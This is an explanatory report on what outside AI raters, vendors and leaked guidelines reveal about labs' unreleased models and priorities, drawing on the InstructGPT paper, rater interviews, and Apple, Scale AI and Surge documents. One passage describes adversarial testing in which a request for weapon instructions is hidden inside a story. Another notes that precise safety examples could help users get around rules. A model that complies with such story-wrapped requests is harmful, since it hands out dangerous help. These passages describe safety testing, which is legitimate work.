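# What outside AI raters can see of unreleased models, training priorities and rival systems

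## What outside raters do and what a task can reveal

Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta build a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In the second stage, called post-training, the developer uses examples, ratings and graded exercises to shape how the model answers, including whether it follows instructions, how long its answers are and what it refuses to do. People outside the company produce much of the material for post-training. They compare answers, correct mistakes, write good answers and draw up checklists for grading. Job advertisements call them annotators, data labelers or AI trainers. This report calls them all raters.

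Many raters never deal with the developer directly. A data vendor, such as Scale AI, Surge AI or Mercor, recruits them and sells their work to the developer. The developer therefore has to show strangers parts of an unfinished product.

Outside raters could learn strategic information, such as what the lab is working on, when it will ship and where its models are weak. A competitor can act on this immediately by changing a launch date or a hiring plan. Algorithmic information covers the lab's training methods, data recipes, reward design and settings. It can save a competitor months of experiments, but it is much harder to work out from what a rater sees on screen.

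### A task's route from the lab to the rater and back

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is OpenAI's unusually full account of how it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version trained to do what users ask. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork. Most prompts came from customers who had typed them into an OpenAI test page. For each prompt in the ranking task, OpenAI's models wrote four to nine answers. A contractor scored every answer from 1 to 7, ticked a set of yes-or-no boxes and ranked the answers from best to worst.

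OpenAI split each ranking into pairs of a better and a worse answer, so a ranking of nine answers produced 36 pairs. It used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the other, and the gap between them represents the odds that a rater would choose the preferred answer. OpenAI then had InstructGPT answer about 31,000 prompts without raters, scored the answers with the reward model and adjusted InstructGPT towards higher scores. In one test, the reward model predicted the choices of the raters who supplied its training data 72.4 percent of the time. Two raters agreed with each other about as often, so a single rating is noisy.

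A lab can repeat the loop, as Ouyang and colleagues describe, by gathering new comparisons on its current best model, training a new reward model on them and then training the next version. This is the basic reason raters see unreleased models. A lab learns little about its newest version's mistakes from ratings of an older version's answers.

A current project divides the work among more people. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 raters for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, Katya, joined a Mercor project in which hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal responses and checklists. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client".

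The checklists are called rubrics. According to Dzieza, the older method of training on graded answers had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for law, finance or advertising, so the labs began paying professionals to write rubrics.

A judge, typically another language model, checks an answer against each criterion in a rubric. Training needs a single number, and Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, describe the common way to get it, which is to add up the points for the criteria the answer satisfies. If a rubric gives 5 points for naming the right statute, 3 for the filing deadline and 2 for noticing a missing fact, an answer that satisfies only the first two criteria earns 8 out of 10. Yazdani and colleagues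 instead propose a statistical model that estimates quality from the whole pattern of passes and failures. Two labs could therefore buy the same rubric and compute different rewards from it, and the rubric's writer would have no way to know.

A rubric can be used as a training signal almost unchanged. *Autorubric* (2026) tried this on 402 prompts, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. The average score in training rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then slipped back. The gain is small, and a check with a different judge model was inconclusive. But the judging cost only about $12, which matters more for secrecy because anyone who obtained a vendor's rubrics could use them cheaply. Labs can also have models write the rubrics. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers and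 marked each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The paper used models because rubrics by human experts were scarce in medicine and science.

### The main kinds of task

The side-by-side comparison is the oldest and simplest rating task. A rater reads two answers to one prompt and says which is better, and often by how much. The rater learns about the model only from the answers and the questions that accompany them.

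Rubric writing mostly passes knowledge from the expert to the lab. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) compares the job to designing a bar exam. In return, the expert learns from the brief which field and what sort of request the rubric covers, and which faults to penalize. Other raters take a finished rubric and write the ideal answer, the "golden output". Some must also write what raters call a reasoning trace, which explains each step towards that answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. This assignment hints at the lab's methods, since a lab has little reason to buy such text except to have a model imitate it or to measure a model against it.

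Dzieza reports that a lab sometimes wants rubrics only for requests that its model cannot yet handle. The rater then has to find a "stumper", a prompt that makes the model fail. One retail expert spent hours asking for inventory-management dashboards until the model failed. Such assignments are among the most revealing, because a project's stumpers together show the model's current weaknesses.

In adversarial safety testing, raters look for prompts that get the model to do something forbidden. A rater might put a request for weapon instructions inside a short story, see whether the model complies, and record how bad the result is. The rater needs to know what is forbidden, so the instructions have to include some version of the safety rules. In a related but milder task for the InstructGPT project, contractors read sentence openings, some of them rude or violent, and scored how toxic each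 model's continuation was from 0 to 2.

The newest work, which Mercor calls world-building, helps develop agents, AI systems that carry out long jobs with software tools. A team of consultants, bankers or lawyers gets email accounts, calendars and chat, and invents a company. Dzieza's example is a mining firm considering whether to enter the data-center business. The team produces a hundred or more documents, and a second team uses them to stump a model working in the simulated office. A rater on such a project can tell that somebody is training or testing an agent for that profession. Raters also came across a team label, Management Consulting World No. 133, and could infer something about scale from the number.

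Recruitment reveals some strategic information before raters see any tasks. Axios' *New gig alert* (2025) relayed reports that OpenAI was working with Juilliard students to teach a model to compose, and with former investment bankers to teach it entry-level Wall Street work. Vendors' advertisements are vaguer. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering that rate to civil rights attorneys. Such an advertisement shows that the vendor expects demand for legal expertise, but does not by itself identify the buyer.

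### One task screen, field by field

The following screen is invented, though it resembles the InstructGPT one in its parts.

| Field | What the rater sees |
|---|---|
| Project name | Heron, Health Safety, batch 14 |
| Prompt | A user who takes a blood thinner asks how much ibuprofen is safe for back pain |
| Answer A | States the usual adult dose and mentions bleeding in the last line |
| Answer B | Explains that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, gives no dose, suggests calling a pharmacist |
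| Criteria | Names the interaction; does not refuse the topic; does not open with a disclaimer |
| Severity scale | 0 (no harm) to 3 (could lead to serious injury); a 3 outweighs every other score |

*Project name.* "Heron" is a code name and means nothing to an outsider. The rest of the line gives the subject, and "batch 14" suggests that the project has run for some time.

A rater learns almost nothing from a single prompt about ibuprofen, but one who sees two hundred medical prompts in a week can infer that either the lab cares about medicine or this vendor happens to have the medical contract. If real users wrote the prompts, the rater also learns something about the lab's customers. In her second Mercor job, Katya evaluated conversations that seemed to come from real users, many of them apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English.

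*The two answers.* The rater can directly observe tone, length, errors and how readily a model refuses, but can't be sure which model wrote each answer. A and B could be two attempts by one prototype, two versions of it, or a prototype and a competitor's product. The screen hides the names, a practice called blinding, so a rater who suspects that B comes from a rival is usually guessing from its style. Even if the guess is correct, the rater learns the result of only one comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had all the ratings and knew which model had written each answer, so they could report that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time.

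A task's criteria are probably its best source of information about the lab's strategy. "Does not open with a disclaimer" suggests that the model, or an earlier version, tends to open with one and that the lab wants it to stop. This inference can be wrong, because a lab may keep a criterion long after it has fixed the fault. The InstructGPT boxes included "Inappropriate for customer assistant", and raters had instructions to settle close cases by asking which answer they would rather get from such an assistant. A careful contractor could have concluded that OpenAI wanted a model that businesses could use with their customers.

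*Severity scale.* The scale shows which safety rules the lab ranks above helpfulness in this project, but the ranking may differ in another. When OpenAI collected training data for InstructGPT, it told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what its researchers "really care about". A contractor who saw only the training instructions could have described them accurately to a reporter and still given a false impression of the company's priorities.

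A rater's screen shows little about the training method. From the format, a rater can infer that the lab collects preferences and probably uses them to train a reward model or for evaluation, but can't tell which. Ouyang and colleagues list the algorithmic details in an appendix, including learning rates, batch sizes, and the strength of the penalty that kept each model near its starting point. They also say that OpenAI used a reward model of 6 billion parameters throughout because training one of 175 billion was less stable, which could have spared a competitor an expensive failure. None of this appears in the fields that the contractors filled in.

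### Raters, vendors and outsiders with the vendor's records

How much the tasks reveal depends on who sees them. A single rater sees one task at a time, may finish only a dozen long ones in a week, and often does not know who the client is. Confidentiality agreements also limit what raters may share, and one Mercor agreement that Dzieza quotes allows them to describe their work only in broad terms.

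The vendor holds every task in the project, along with the guidelines and the customer's name, so it can measure a weakness that looks like bad luck to a single rater. If one model beats another in 60 percent of comparisons, someone who has seen 50 of them, and knows which model wrote each answer, can estimate the true rate only to within about 14 percentage points either way. With 20,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to less than one point. But if the lab removes the labels that tie each answer to a model before it sends the work out, the vendor still has the prompts and answers but can't calculate either model's win rate.

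A large vendor also handles work from several competing labs at once. Zhidongxi's summary (2026) of a report by The Information names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among Mercor's main clients, along with newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* describes plans for an Asian office that would seek more clients, including Chinese model developers. Nothing in these reports suggests that Mercor passes one lab's work to another, but the labs rely on its internal safeguards to keep their work separate.

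An outsider who obtains the vendor's records, whether through theft or because someone left a file open to the public, has as broad a view as the vendor and has signed no confidentiality agreement. If the outsider works for a rival lab, colleagues there will know how to read the material and can train on it. But the outsider lacks context, such as the meaning of internal labels and anything the vendor and the lab it works for settled in conversation. There may also be more than one set of records. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers by the union and the advocacy group TechEquity, found "complex webs of contractors" between the people who do the work and the technology companies that use it.

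### How many people do this work

Vendors report large workforces, but adding up their figures would overstate the total because one person can sign up with several vendors. According to Dzieza, Mercor says it has around 30,000 professionals on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees. The Scale figure seems to count everyone registered, and the number working on any given day is unknown. Fortune (2026), citing a Mercor spokesperson, reports that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80 percent of them in the United States.

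Hours vary from about 10 a week to 40 or more. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If 30,000 people a week shared that money in the first half of 2026, each received a little over $500 a week on average, or a few hours' work at professional rates. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) describes recruitment at $100 an hour or more, while the 160 workers whom the Communications Workers of America surveyed reported a median of $15. The averages combine two rather different workforces, and the better-paid one gets the tasks that reveal most about what a lab's model cannot do.

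A single job can involve thousands of people. Meta's Musen project at Mercor had more than 5,000 workers at its peak, two of them told Business Insider. They took videos from Instagram Reels and tagged what was in them, for $21 an hour. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor told them on November 11, 2025, that the project was ending because of "project scope changes". Mercor then offered them places on a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour. Workers who moved to Nova found most of the chat channels gone and could no longer send one another direct messages, according to Dzieza.

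The number of people on a project is a poor measure of how much it exposes. OpenAI needed about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, while Meta's video-tagging project had 5,000 workers. A secret is far harder to keep among that many people, and the press learned the project's name, its customer, what it paid and that it had ended. The workers could report that Meta was paying for detailed descriptions of Reels, which is useful strategic information, but the work as they described it did not involve judging an unreleased model's answers.

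Some raters work directly for the lab and know whose model they are working on. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes one journalist who spent six months at xAI, where she corrected the Grok chatbot's transcriptions and traced how it had arrived at false statements about the news.

### What developers publish about the instructions

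OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper included long excerpts from the labeling instructions, a link to the full text and pictures of the rating screen. Developers have generally become less open since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 points in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, with training data among the least disclosed subjects. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second place to second-to-last.

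One of the 2025 questions asks what instructions a developer gives the people who produce its data. The overall scores do not show how companies did on that question, and part of the fall may reflect the new set of questions the index adopted that year. But Wan and colleagues also found cases where a company stopped disclosing something it had previously made public.

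## What raters say they can see

Developers publish little about this work, so much of what outsiders know comes from raters who agreed to talk. For *AI Is a Lot of Work*, published in The Verge and New York Magazine about three years before his feature on Mercor, Dzieza (2023) interviewed more than two dozen raters around the world over six months. Many of them trained chatbots, and about as many did routine labeling for products such as smart refrigerators and security cameras. They were a reporter's contacts, not a random sample, so their accounts can show what some raters knew but not how common that knowledge was.

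### Code names and small tasks

The raters Dzieza met in 2023 generally knew only that they were training AI for companies somewhere else. In Nairobi, a man he calls Joe taught 50 recruits at a time in a two-week course. Joe's graduates went home to work on projects called Crab Generation, Whale Segment, Woodland Gyro and Pillbox Bratwurst. They had to keep quiet about the work, though they rarely knew what it was for. Someone drawing boxes around cars in street footage could guess that the customer was building a self-driving car, but the purpose was much harder to guess for someone uploading selfies, first with a blank face, then grinning, then in a motorcycle helmet. Another rater, Victor, once spent 36 hours straight labeling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds and had no idea why.

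Most of Joe's students knew the vendor only as Remotasks, and Joe learned from Dzieza that it belonged to Scale AI. Neither company's website mentioned the other. Scale said Remotasks had a different name because customers demanded confidentiality.

Dzieza signed up for Remotasks himself. A project called GFD Chunking turned out to be labeling clothes in social-media photographs, with 43 printed pages of instructions. He had to label shoes but not flippers, and a shirt's reflection as well as the shirt. A rater on this project could learn exactly how the customer defined clothing without finding out who the customer was or why it wanted the labels.

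According to Dzieza, customers insist on secrecy because labeling reveals a lot about the systems they are developing, and because it takes so many people that leaks are hard to prevent. In NPR's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans helping to train*, he said that raters get a "ground-level view into what these companies are working on". Yet in Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023), he said that they "couldn't really tell you much" even if they wanted to. These statements can both be true, because the workforce as a whole sees a good deal of what a customer is collecting, while each rater sees a small piece and is told not to discuss it with the others. Dzieza's account is good evidence that customers feared leaks, but it contains no example of a competitor learning something from a rater.

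Anna, a Texan who had answered a generic advertisement for online work, had the best view of a model of anyone in his 2023 feature. Remotasks put her in a chat room with 1,500 people who were training a project called Dolphin. She talked to a chatbot all day, chose the better of its two answers each time and explained her choice. When both were bad, she sometimes wrote a better one. She had to judge accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and to check that the chatbot did not give medical or financial advice or present itself as a person. She later discovered that Dolphin was Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind.

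DeepMind had already described Sparrow in a research paper. But Anna could still have told a competitor that DeepMind was paying a large group of raters to work on it, which faults they had to look for, and what the chatbot still got wrong after months of work. She could not have explained how DeepMind used her choices to improve the model.

### Why expert assignments show more

The secrecy had not loosened by the time of Dzieza's 2026 feature. Nobody told Katya whose AI her rubrics were training or what the project was for. Ernest, a former tutor, slowed recordings of conversations to a tenth of their speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped talking. In many clips, someone talked to a chatbot and interjected "huh" or "I see". Ernest assumed the customer wanted a model that could hold a natural conversation, but he did not know. Raters were so afraid of breaking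 their confidentiality agreements that they disguised even the code names on public forums, writing "Poe" for "Raven".

The work had changed, though. Victor could label a knee without knowing anything about the product, but a rubric writer who also has to find questions that stump the model needs to work out why it failed. These writers are usually specialists who can judge the answer. A chemist can tell whether a model has misunderstood a reaction or just copied a number wrongly, which a general rater might miss. The lab is paying for this judgment, so it can't easily hide the model's mistakes from the person who has to find them.

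Raters who stay long enough can also watch a model improve. One man with a master's degree in linguistics had steady rubric work for a year. Late in 2025 he noticed that the models were becoming harder to beat. Whatever obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, the model found the right papers. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week and could now barely finish one. Everyone else on the project had the same experience before it ended.

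This is better strategic information than anything Joe's students could have reported. A competitor who heard it would learn that some lab's model had become good at finding specialist literature and that the lab had stopped paying for help with it. But the linguist could not say what had caused the improvement. The lab might have trained on his rubrics, given the model a better search tool or switched to a larger model, and the task would have looked much the same in each case.

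Raters can also learn from when work starts and stops. People across the industry described a common pattern to Dzieza, in which a lab finds that its model is weak in chemistry and a vendor hires chemists to produce a batch of data. The work then stops while the lab checks whether the batch helped. It may resume with different instructions, continue with only organic chemists, or be replaced by a biology project. A chemist kept on after the others leave could reasonably infer that the model is still weak in organic chemistry. Engineers and vendors told Dzieza in 2023 that demand also rises when a developer is trying to meet a launch date.

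But a pause is hard for raters to interpret, and they would often be wrong to treat it as evidence about the model. A senior employee of a large data company told Dzieza that labs withhold information from vendors too, and that planned purchases can fall through. Other delays happen because labs are looking for a better price or don't yet know what data they need.

Some assignments last for months, while others end before the rater can learn much. Futurism, citing a Wall Street Journal report, mentions a video editor who had been captioning and rating clips for Mercor for six months. Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor canceled it a few days later.

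Raters can do detailed work without learning who the client is. One who wrote about the job for The Spinoff had to find public-domain images, invent questions about them, such as how two members of a royal family tree were related, and write the ideal answers. Some images had to support two or three questions, each building on the last. The rater knew what skill the client wanted but not who the client was. A competitor would learn little from this, because it could already have guessed that one of its rivals was probably working on reasoning about images.

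### What surveys and fieldwork found

The Communications Workers of America and TechEquity studied US raters between April and July 2025. They tested their questionnaire on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared it on social media and through networks of workers. They received 160 responses and interviewed 15 of the respondents for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

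The study gives no figure for how many respondents knew their client or the purpose of their work, but many of the people it quotes name Google. Kirn Gill II, who rated Google search results through Telus, knew why he was comparing them. He explained that Google runs the same query through two versions of its search algorithm and shows the results side by side. Presumably, at least one of the versions was not yet in general use. A rater for the subcontractor Digitive recalled a meeting with the man in charge of all rating projects for Google.

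One rater on Google projects came close to describing a training method. "We've rated AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks," the rater said, concluding that the company wanted AI to do more of the raters' work. The inference is sensible, but the rater did not describe how Google would train such a system or how much it relied on one. Other respondents knew far less. One, who worked on several platforms, had labeled satellite images and wanted to know what they were for. The study also found that 52 percent believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs. That figure measures what people expect from the technology and is weak evidence of what they knew about a particular project.

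Raters can also see how much effort a client is putting in. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing*, quotes the newspaper's interviews with raters at GlobalLogic. Three of them said the company had hired 25 "super raters" for Google's AI in 2023, and workers put the later number at almost 2,000. These are the workers' own numbers, but even from rough figures a competitor could learn that Google had greatly expanded the work.

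Academic researchers have spent longer inside the vendors' offices, though mostly before chatbots became the main business. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed labeling firms in Buenos Aires and Sofia in the summer of 2019 and conducted 24 interviews with raters, managers and engineers. At the firm in Sofia, a team outlined and graded damage in photographs of cars for a Spanish client. Only the firm's founder had some idea of the product, which she thought was probably an app for reporting damage to an insurer. Ali, who picked and briefed the team and reviewed its work every day, did not know and told the researchers, "I don't ask about this."

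Yet the client asked the researchers not to publish its labels and commands, because it considered them a strategic advantage. Ali's team worked all day with this material without knowing its purpose. The label list would have been just as useful to a competitor if it had come from someone who didn't understand it. Interviews about what raters understand can therefore underestimate how much they could pass on.

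Some raters have also passed material to other companies' chatbots, apparently without meaning to leak anything. A Kenyan rater told Dzieza in 2023 that he was having ChatGPT rate another chatbot's answers on seven criteria, which suggests that he gave OpenAI's product both the answers and the criteria. In the 2026 feature, a retail expert whose target time had fallen from eight hours to three and a half pasted her prompt into ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot and asked how to make it unanswerable. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft noticed, and one prompt reveals little. But a lab that pushes its vendors to work faster may be encouraging raters to use chatbots this way.

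Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, extended the fieldwork to three platforms in Venezuela and a labeling firm in Argentina. Between 2019 and 2021 they interviewed 41 raters, six managers and eight people who ordered data, and collected 210 instruction documents. They found that the people giving the instructions sometimes deliberately withheld the purpose of the work. At the Argentine firm, raters had to photograph their own and their relatives' identity cards, then make altered copies, to train a detector of fake documents. The raters were uneasy about this, and their managers had to reassure them "without revealing too much of the client's idea", as one manager put it, because the firm had signed a confidentiality agreement.

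Some raters in this study knew more than others about what they were working on. Trainers at one Venezuelan platform told recruits that their work was teaching a self-driving car how to behave. Other raters worked on the internal platform of a large search company and sometimes compared its results with a competitor's. Raters also shared instructions more widely than the customers intended. They gave some to the researchers and wrote guides for one another in Spanish, since most had limited English and the official text was hard to follow.

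### How raters identified a client or a model

The clues raters describe vary considerably in strength. Some reveal only the vendor or the purpose of the work, which is easy to mistake for knowing whose model it is.

| Clue | Conclusion | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Managers or the job itself named the client | Google, for raters at Telus and GlobalLogic (Communications Workers of America) | Direct knowledge, from several workers |
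| The chatbot's answers about itself | Dolphin was DeepMind's Sparrow (Dzieza) | Well supported |
| The chatbot's answer when asked for its company's terms of service | The client's name, for several unnamed raters (Dzieza) | Reported without details to check |
| Instructions almost identical to OpenAI's | Victor had trained ChatGPT (Dzieza) | A guess, which Dzieza calls likely |
| A brand in the material, followed by a web search | A rater labeling calls to Domino's worked for a 25-year-old billionaire (Dzieza) | Plausible, but apparently identifies the vendor's founder |
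| Client handbooks with each marketplace's terms and conditions | The online retailer behind a moderation task (Miceli and Posada) | An inference from the documents, since no rater describes making it |
| The content of the recordings | Ernest was helping a model converse naturally (Dzieza's 2026 feature) | A guess about purpose only |

Anna asked the chatbot, "What is your purpose, Sparrow?" and received a link to DeepMind's website. A chatbot can be wrong about its own origin, so the link alone does not prove that DeepMind made it. But Geoffrey Irving, a research scientist at DeepMind, told Dzieza what the company paid Sparrow's raters, which confirms that DeepMind used paid raters for the model Anna named. Irving did not mention the code name.

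Victor's case is weaker because OpenAI had published its InstructGPT instructions in 2022. Another developer could have copied them, so a close match does not show that the answers came from an OpenAI model.

Later reporting can also strengthen a guess. In 2023 Dzieza found eight raters who had ended up on Taskup.ai, DataAnnotation.tech and similar bare websites. The sites appeared to belong to Surge AI, but its chief executive, Edwin Chen, would neither confirm nor deny it. In a 2026 feature, Dzieza describes Data Annotation Tech as Surge's work platform, without qualification. But a rater who had correctly traced the site to Surge in 2023 still had at least five possible clients to consider, because Surge's customers that year included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic.

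### Who talks, and what they cannot know

People who talk to reporters differ from those who stay quiet. Most of Dzieza's 2023 interviewees asked for pseudonyms because they feared losing access to the work. They may have been unusually curious or unusually angry about their pay, and curious raters are more likely to have asked a chatbot who made it. This would make raters look better informed than they are. Confidentiality agreements would have the opposite effect if they keep those who know the most from talking. Casilli's *New Report by AFP* reproduces the case of a worker who said that a former employer owed her about $900 but could not name the company because of an agreement she had signed.

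Miceli and Posada found their Venezuelan interviewees through Facebook and Discord groups and those people's contacts, and warn that this favors people from the same social circles. Members of such groups exchange tips and guides, so they probably know more than someone working alone. In Sofia, the firm's founder proposed the interviewees, and some spoke too little English to answer fully. Both firms also required the researchers to sign confidentiality agreements before starting, which kept the clients' names out of their paper. The union study probably reached a disproportionate number of people on Google projects because of its links to the Alphabet Workers Union. None of these studies was designed to measure leaks, so their results can't be used to calculate what share of raters could identify a client.

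A rater may also describe a task honestly and accurately and still miss the most important fact about it. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* recounts an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism into Big Safari, a secret US military unit. The unit's suppliers included Appen, a large data vendor, and gig workers in Africa had helped the unit without knowing it. A survey taken at the time could have recorded what these workers labeled, how long it took and what they earned, but not that they were working for the US military.

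## What leaked instructions and rubrics disclosed

Journalists have obtained many documents like the label list that Ali's team used in Sofia, some from raters and some from files that vendors left open on the web. Readers of these documents don't have to rely on a rater's memory or guesses about the purpose of the work. But the documents show only the instructions raters received. The lab may have ignored the ratings or changed the rules a week later.

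### Apple's rules for an unreleased assistant

Search Engine Land's *Apple’s Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes a 170-page Apple manual, Preference Ranking V3.3 Vendor, dated January 27, 2025, and marked confidential. The rater first decides whether the user's request is clear and appropriate, then scores each answer separately for following instructions, language, concision, truthfulness, harmfulness and overall satisfaction. Finally, the rater compares the answers side by side, choosing from "much better", "better", "slightly better" and "same".

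Apple defined these categories in detail. An answer can miss a requested word count by 5 percent and still count as fully following instructions. If the user supplies a passage to work from, an answer that adds a true fact from elsewhere counts as untruthful. Writing "soccer" to a British user is a fault, and so is giving a Canadian user a reading list of only Canadian authors, unless the user asked for one. A harmful answer fails however helpful it is. The rating tool enforces some of these rules: it blocks the top satisfaction score for any answer that is even slightly harmful or not fully truthful.

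That last feature is about as close as the manual comes to describing a method. A competitor could copy it and get cleaner ratings, but much of the rest was familiar. For example, Apple advised raters to ask which answer they would rather receive themselves, which is nearly the advice OpenAI published with InstructGPT. More usefully, a competitor could infer that Apple wanted an assistant that could keep track of a conversation, answer from a document and sound native in many countries, though it could not have been sure which product this was. Search Engine Land suspected Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, but thought it could also be the voice assistant Siri.

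The manual was also less secret than its markings suggest. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) notes that version 3.1 had been on the open web for some time. Apple issued that version on September 23, 2024, version 3.2 on November 11 and version 3.3 in January 2025, apparently without large changes. A competitor who already had version 3.1 would have learned from the leak mainly that Apple's standards had changed little in four months.

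Politico found larger changes by comparing guidelines raters used between 2024 and early 2025 with a set Apple issued in March 2025. About 200 raters at the Barcelona office of TransPerfect, a translation and data company, used the guidelines to judge answers from an unreleased chatbot. iThinkDifferent's *How Trump’s return is reshaping Apple AI guidelines ahead of 2026 launch* reports that each rater handled around 30 prompts a day; if all 200 kept that pace, the office handled about 6,000. Nobody told the raters they were working for Apple, although the documents mentioned the company dozens of times.

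The differences below come from two accounts of Politico's report: 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* and a more skeptical one by AppleInsider. DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.

| Subject | Earlier guidelines | March 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance and racism | A section on intolerance and a mention of systemic racism | Neither; a note explains that discrimination is harmful |
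| Sensitive topics | LGBTQ+ rights, gun control, disputed territories in general | The same, plus DEI policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan |
| "Radical" as a political label | Discriminatory | Inflammatory |
| Mentions of Donald Trump | 3 | 11 |

A competitor with both versions could tell that vaccines and elections were recent additions to Apple's list of sensitive topics, and roughly when Apple had added them. The March version alone didn't show which topics had worried Apple for years. Apple had also added sections on "longitudinal risks", including users who become emotionally attached to AI. A company has more reason to worry about this if it expects people to have long conversations with its product.

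The comparison doesn't show what Apple wanted the assistant to say. Marking a topic as sensitive meant raters had to look more closely at the answer and expect more context and evidence. According to 9to5Mac, the March guidelines gave more detail on Trump but did not change how the model should ultimately behave towards him. AppleInsider considers the whole list a routine update in which Apple added whatever had become contentious. That is a reasonable explanation for the new topics but a weaker one for the section on intolerance, which had not gone out of date.

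In the January manual, Apple still listed "intolerant" answers among the harmful ones. If the March guidelines that Politico reported on belonged to the same series, Apple removed the section within about two months of Trump's inauguration on January 20. But the March document had 125 pages and the January one had 170, so they may have been different manuals. Apple had also already listed its brand, people and products as a harm category in January. According to Particle.news' *Apple Disputes Report of AI Guideline Changes Tied to Trump’s Return*, Politico described "Apple Brand Impacts", which covered the company, its executives and its reputation, as a new category. Apple may have expanded the earlier category in March.

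Apple told Politico that claims it had shifted its approach or policy were "completely false", and that it regularly updates the topics it uses to test its models. Phil Shawe, TransPerfect's president and co-chief executive, also called "these claims" completely false, without specifying which ones. He said his company had received more than 70 updates over the past year and that none had changed any policy. Neither company denied the edits. Apple may have rewritten what raters look for without considering it a policy change, in which case the denials and the leaked text are both accurate.

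Shawe's figure is useful to a competitor because it shows that Apple was sending out more than one update a week, so the March rules may not have lasted long. In its statement, Apple also described vendors as evaluating its models, so a competitor could not assume that Apple trained on the ratings.

Digital Journal's *Apple takes another shot at AI, turns to Google for help* (2026) reports that the iPhone AI overhaul Apple unveiled in June 2026 relied on help from Google. Turning to Google was Apple's most important decision, but none of the reported guidelines mention it. A competitor who studied the Barcelona documents would have learned a good deal only about the manners Apple wanted in an assistant.

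### Scale AI's files on three competing labs

Business Insider reviewed 85 Scale AI documents, thousands of pages in all, that anyone with a link could open. They included material for Google, xAI and Meta, which Ticong (2025) summarizes by client in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

At least seven confidential manuals covered faults in Google's chatbot Bard, such as difficulty with complex questions, and how raters should address them. A competitor can use a list of such faults to decide what to advertise or which tests to publish. But the list goes out of date quickly, and these manuals were probably more than a year old when the files came to light in June 2025, because Google had renamed Bard Gemini in February 2024. Competitors could also have found many of Bard's faults by using it.

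The xAI files described at least ten projects. One, Project Xylophone, had 700 prompts meant to improve conversation on a wide range of topics. A competitor could have run the prompts on its own model and compared the answers with those of xAI's public chatbot. The prompts alone would have been of limited use for training, since InstructGPT used tens of thousands.

The Meta files included labeled audio clips for training a chatbot to speak, along with standards for expressiveness. The clips were probably more useful than the standards, because it is hard to describe how lively a voice should be, and graded recordings show what Meta meant.

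Because the files all came from one vendor, Scale, a reader could also compare the three clients. xAI was paying for better conversation, Meta for expressive speech and Google for answers to complex questions. Scale tried to hide the clients' names but did so inconsistently, and some files still carried Google's branding. The files cover only projects that each company gave to Scale, and a lab may send its most sensitive work to another vendor or keep it in-house.

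### Surge AI's safety rules and website list

The magazine Inc. uncovered safety guidelines that Surge AI last updated in July 2024. Among the examples Futurism recounts from them, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people want to push an agenda, but it can tell a joke about gay people if the joke is not insulting. It should not answer someone who asks how to break into an office building, but it can explain in general terms how people avoid security and look for unsecured entrances.

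Such examples show where Surge drew the line far more precisely than a rule against helping with anything illegal would. They might also help a user get around the rule, because the permitted request is so close to the forbidden one.

A competitor would first have wanted to know whose chatbot the rules were for, but Surge had several client labs and the examples do not identify one. Surge told Inc. that the document was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research". The July 2024 update casts some doubt on the first claim, though much of the text could be older. If the second claim is right, the guidelines show how Surge thought about safety, and a competitor could not learn from them what rules any lab was using.

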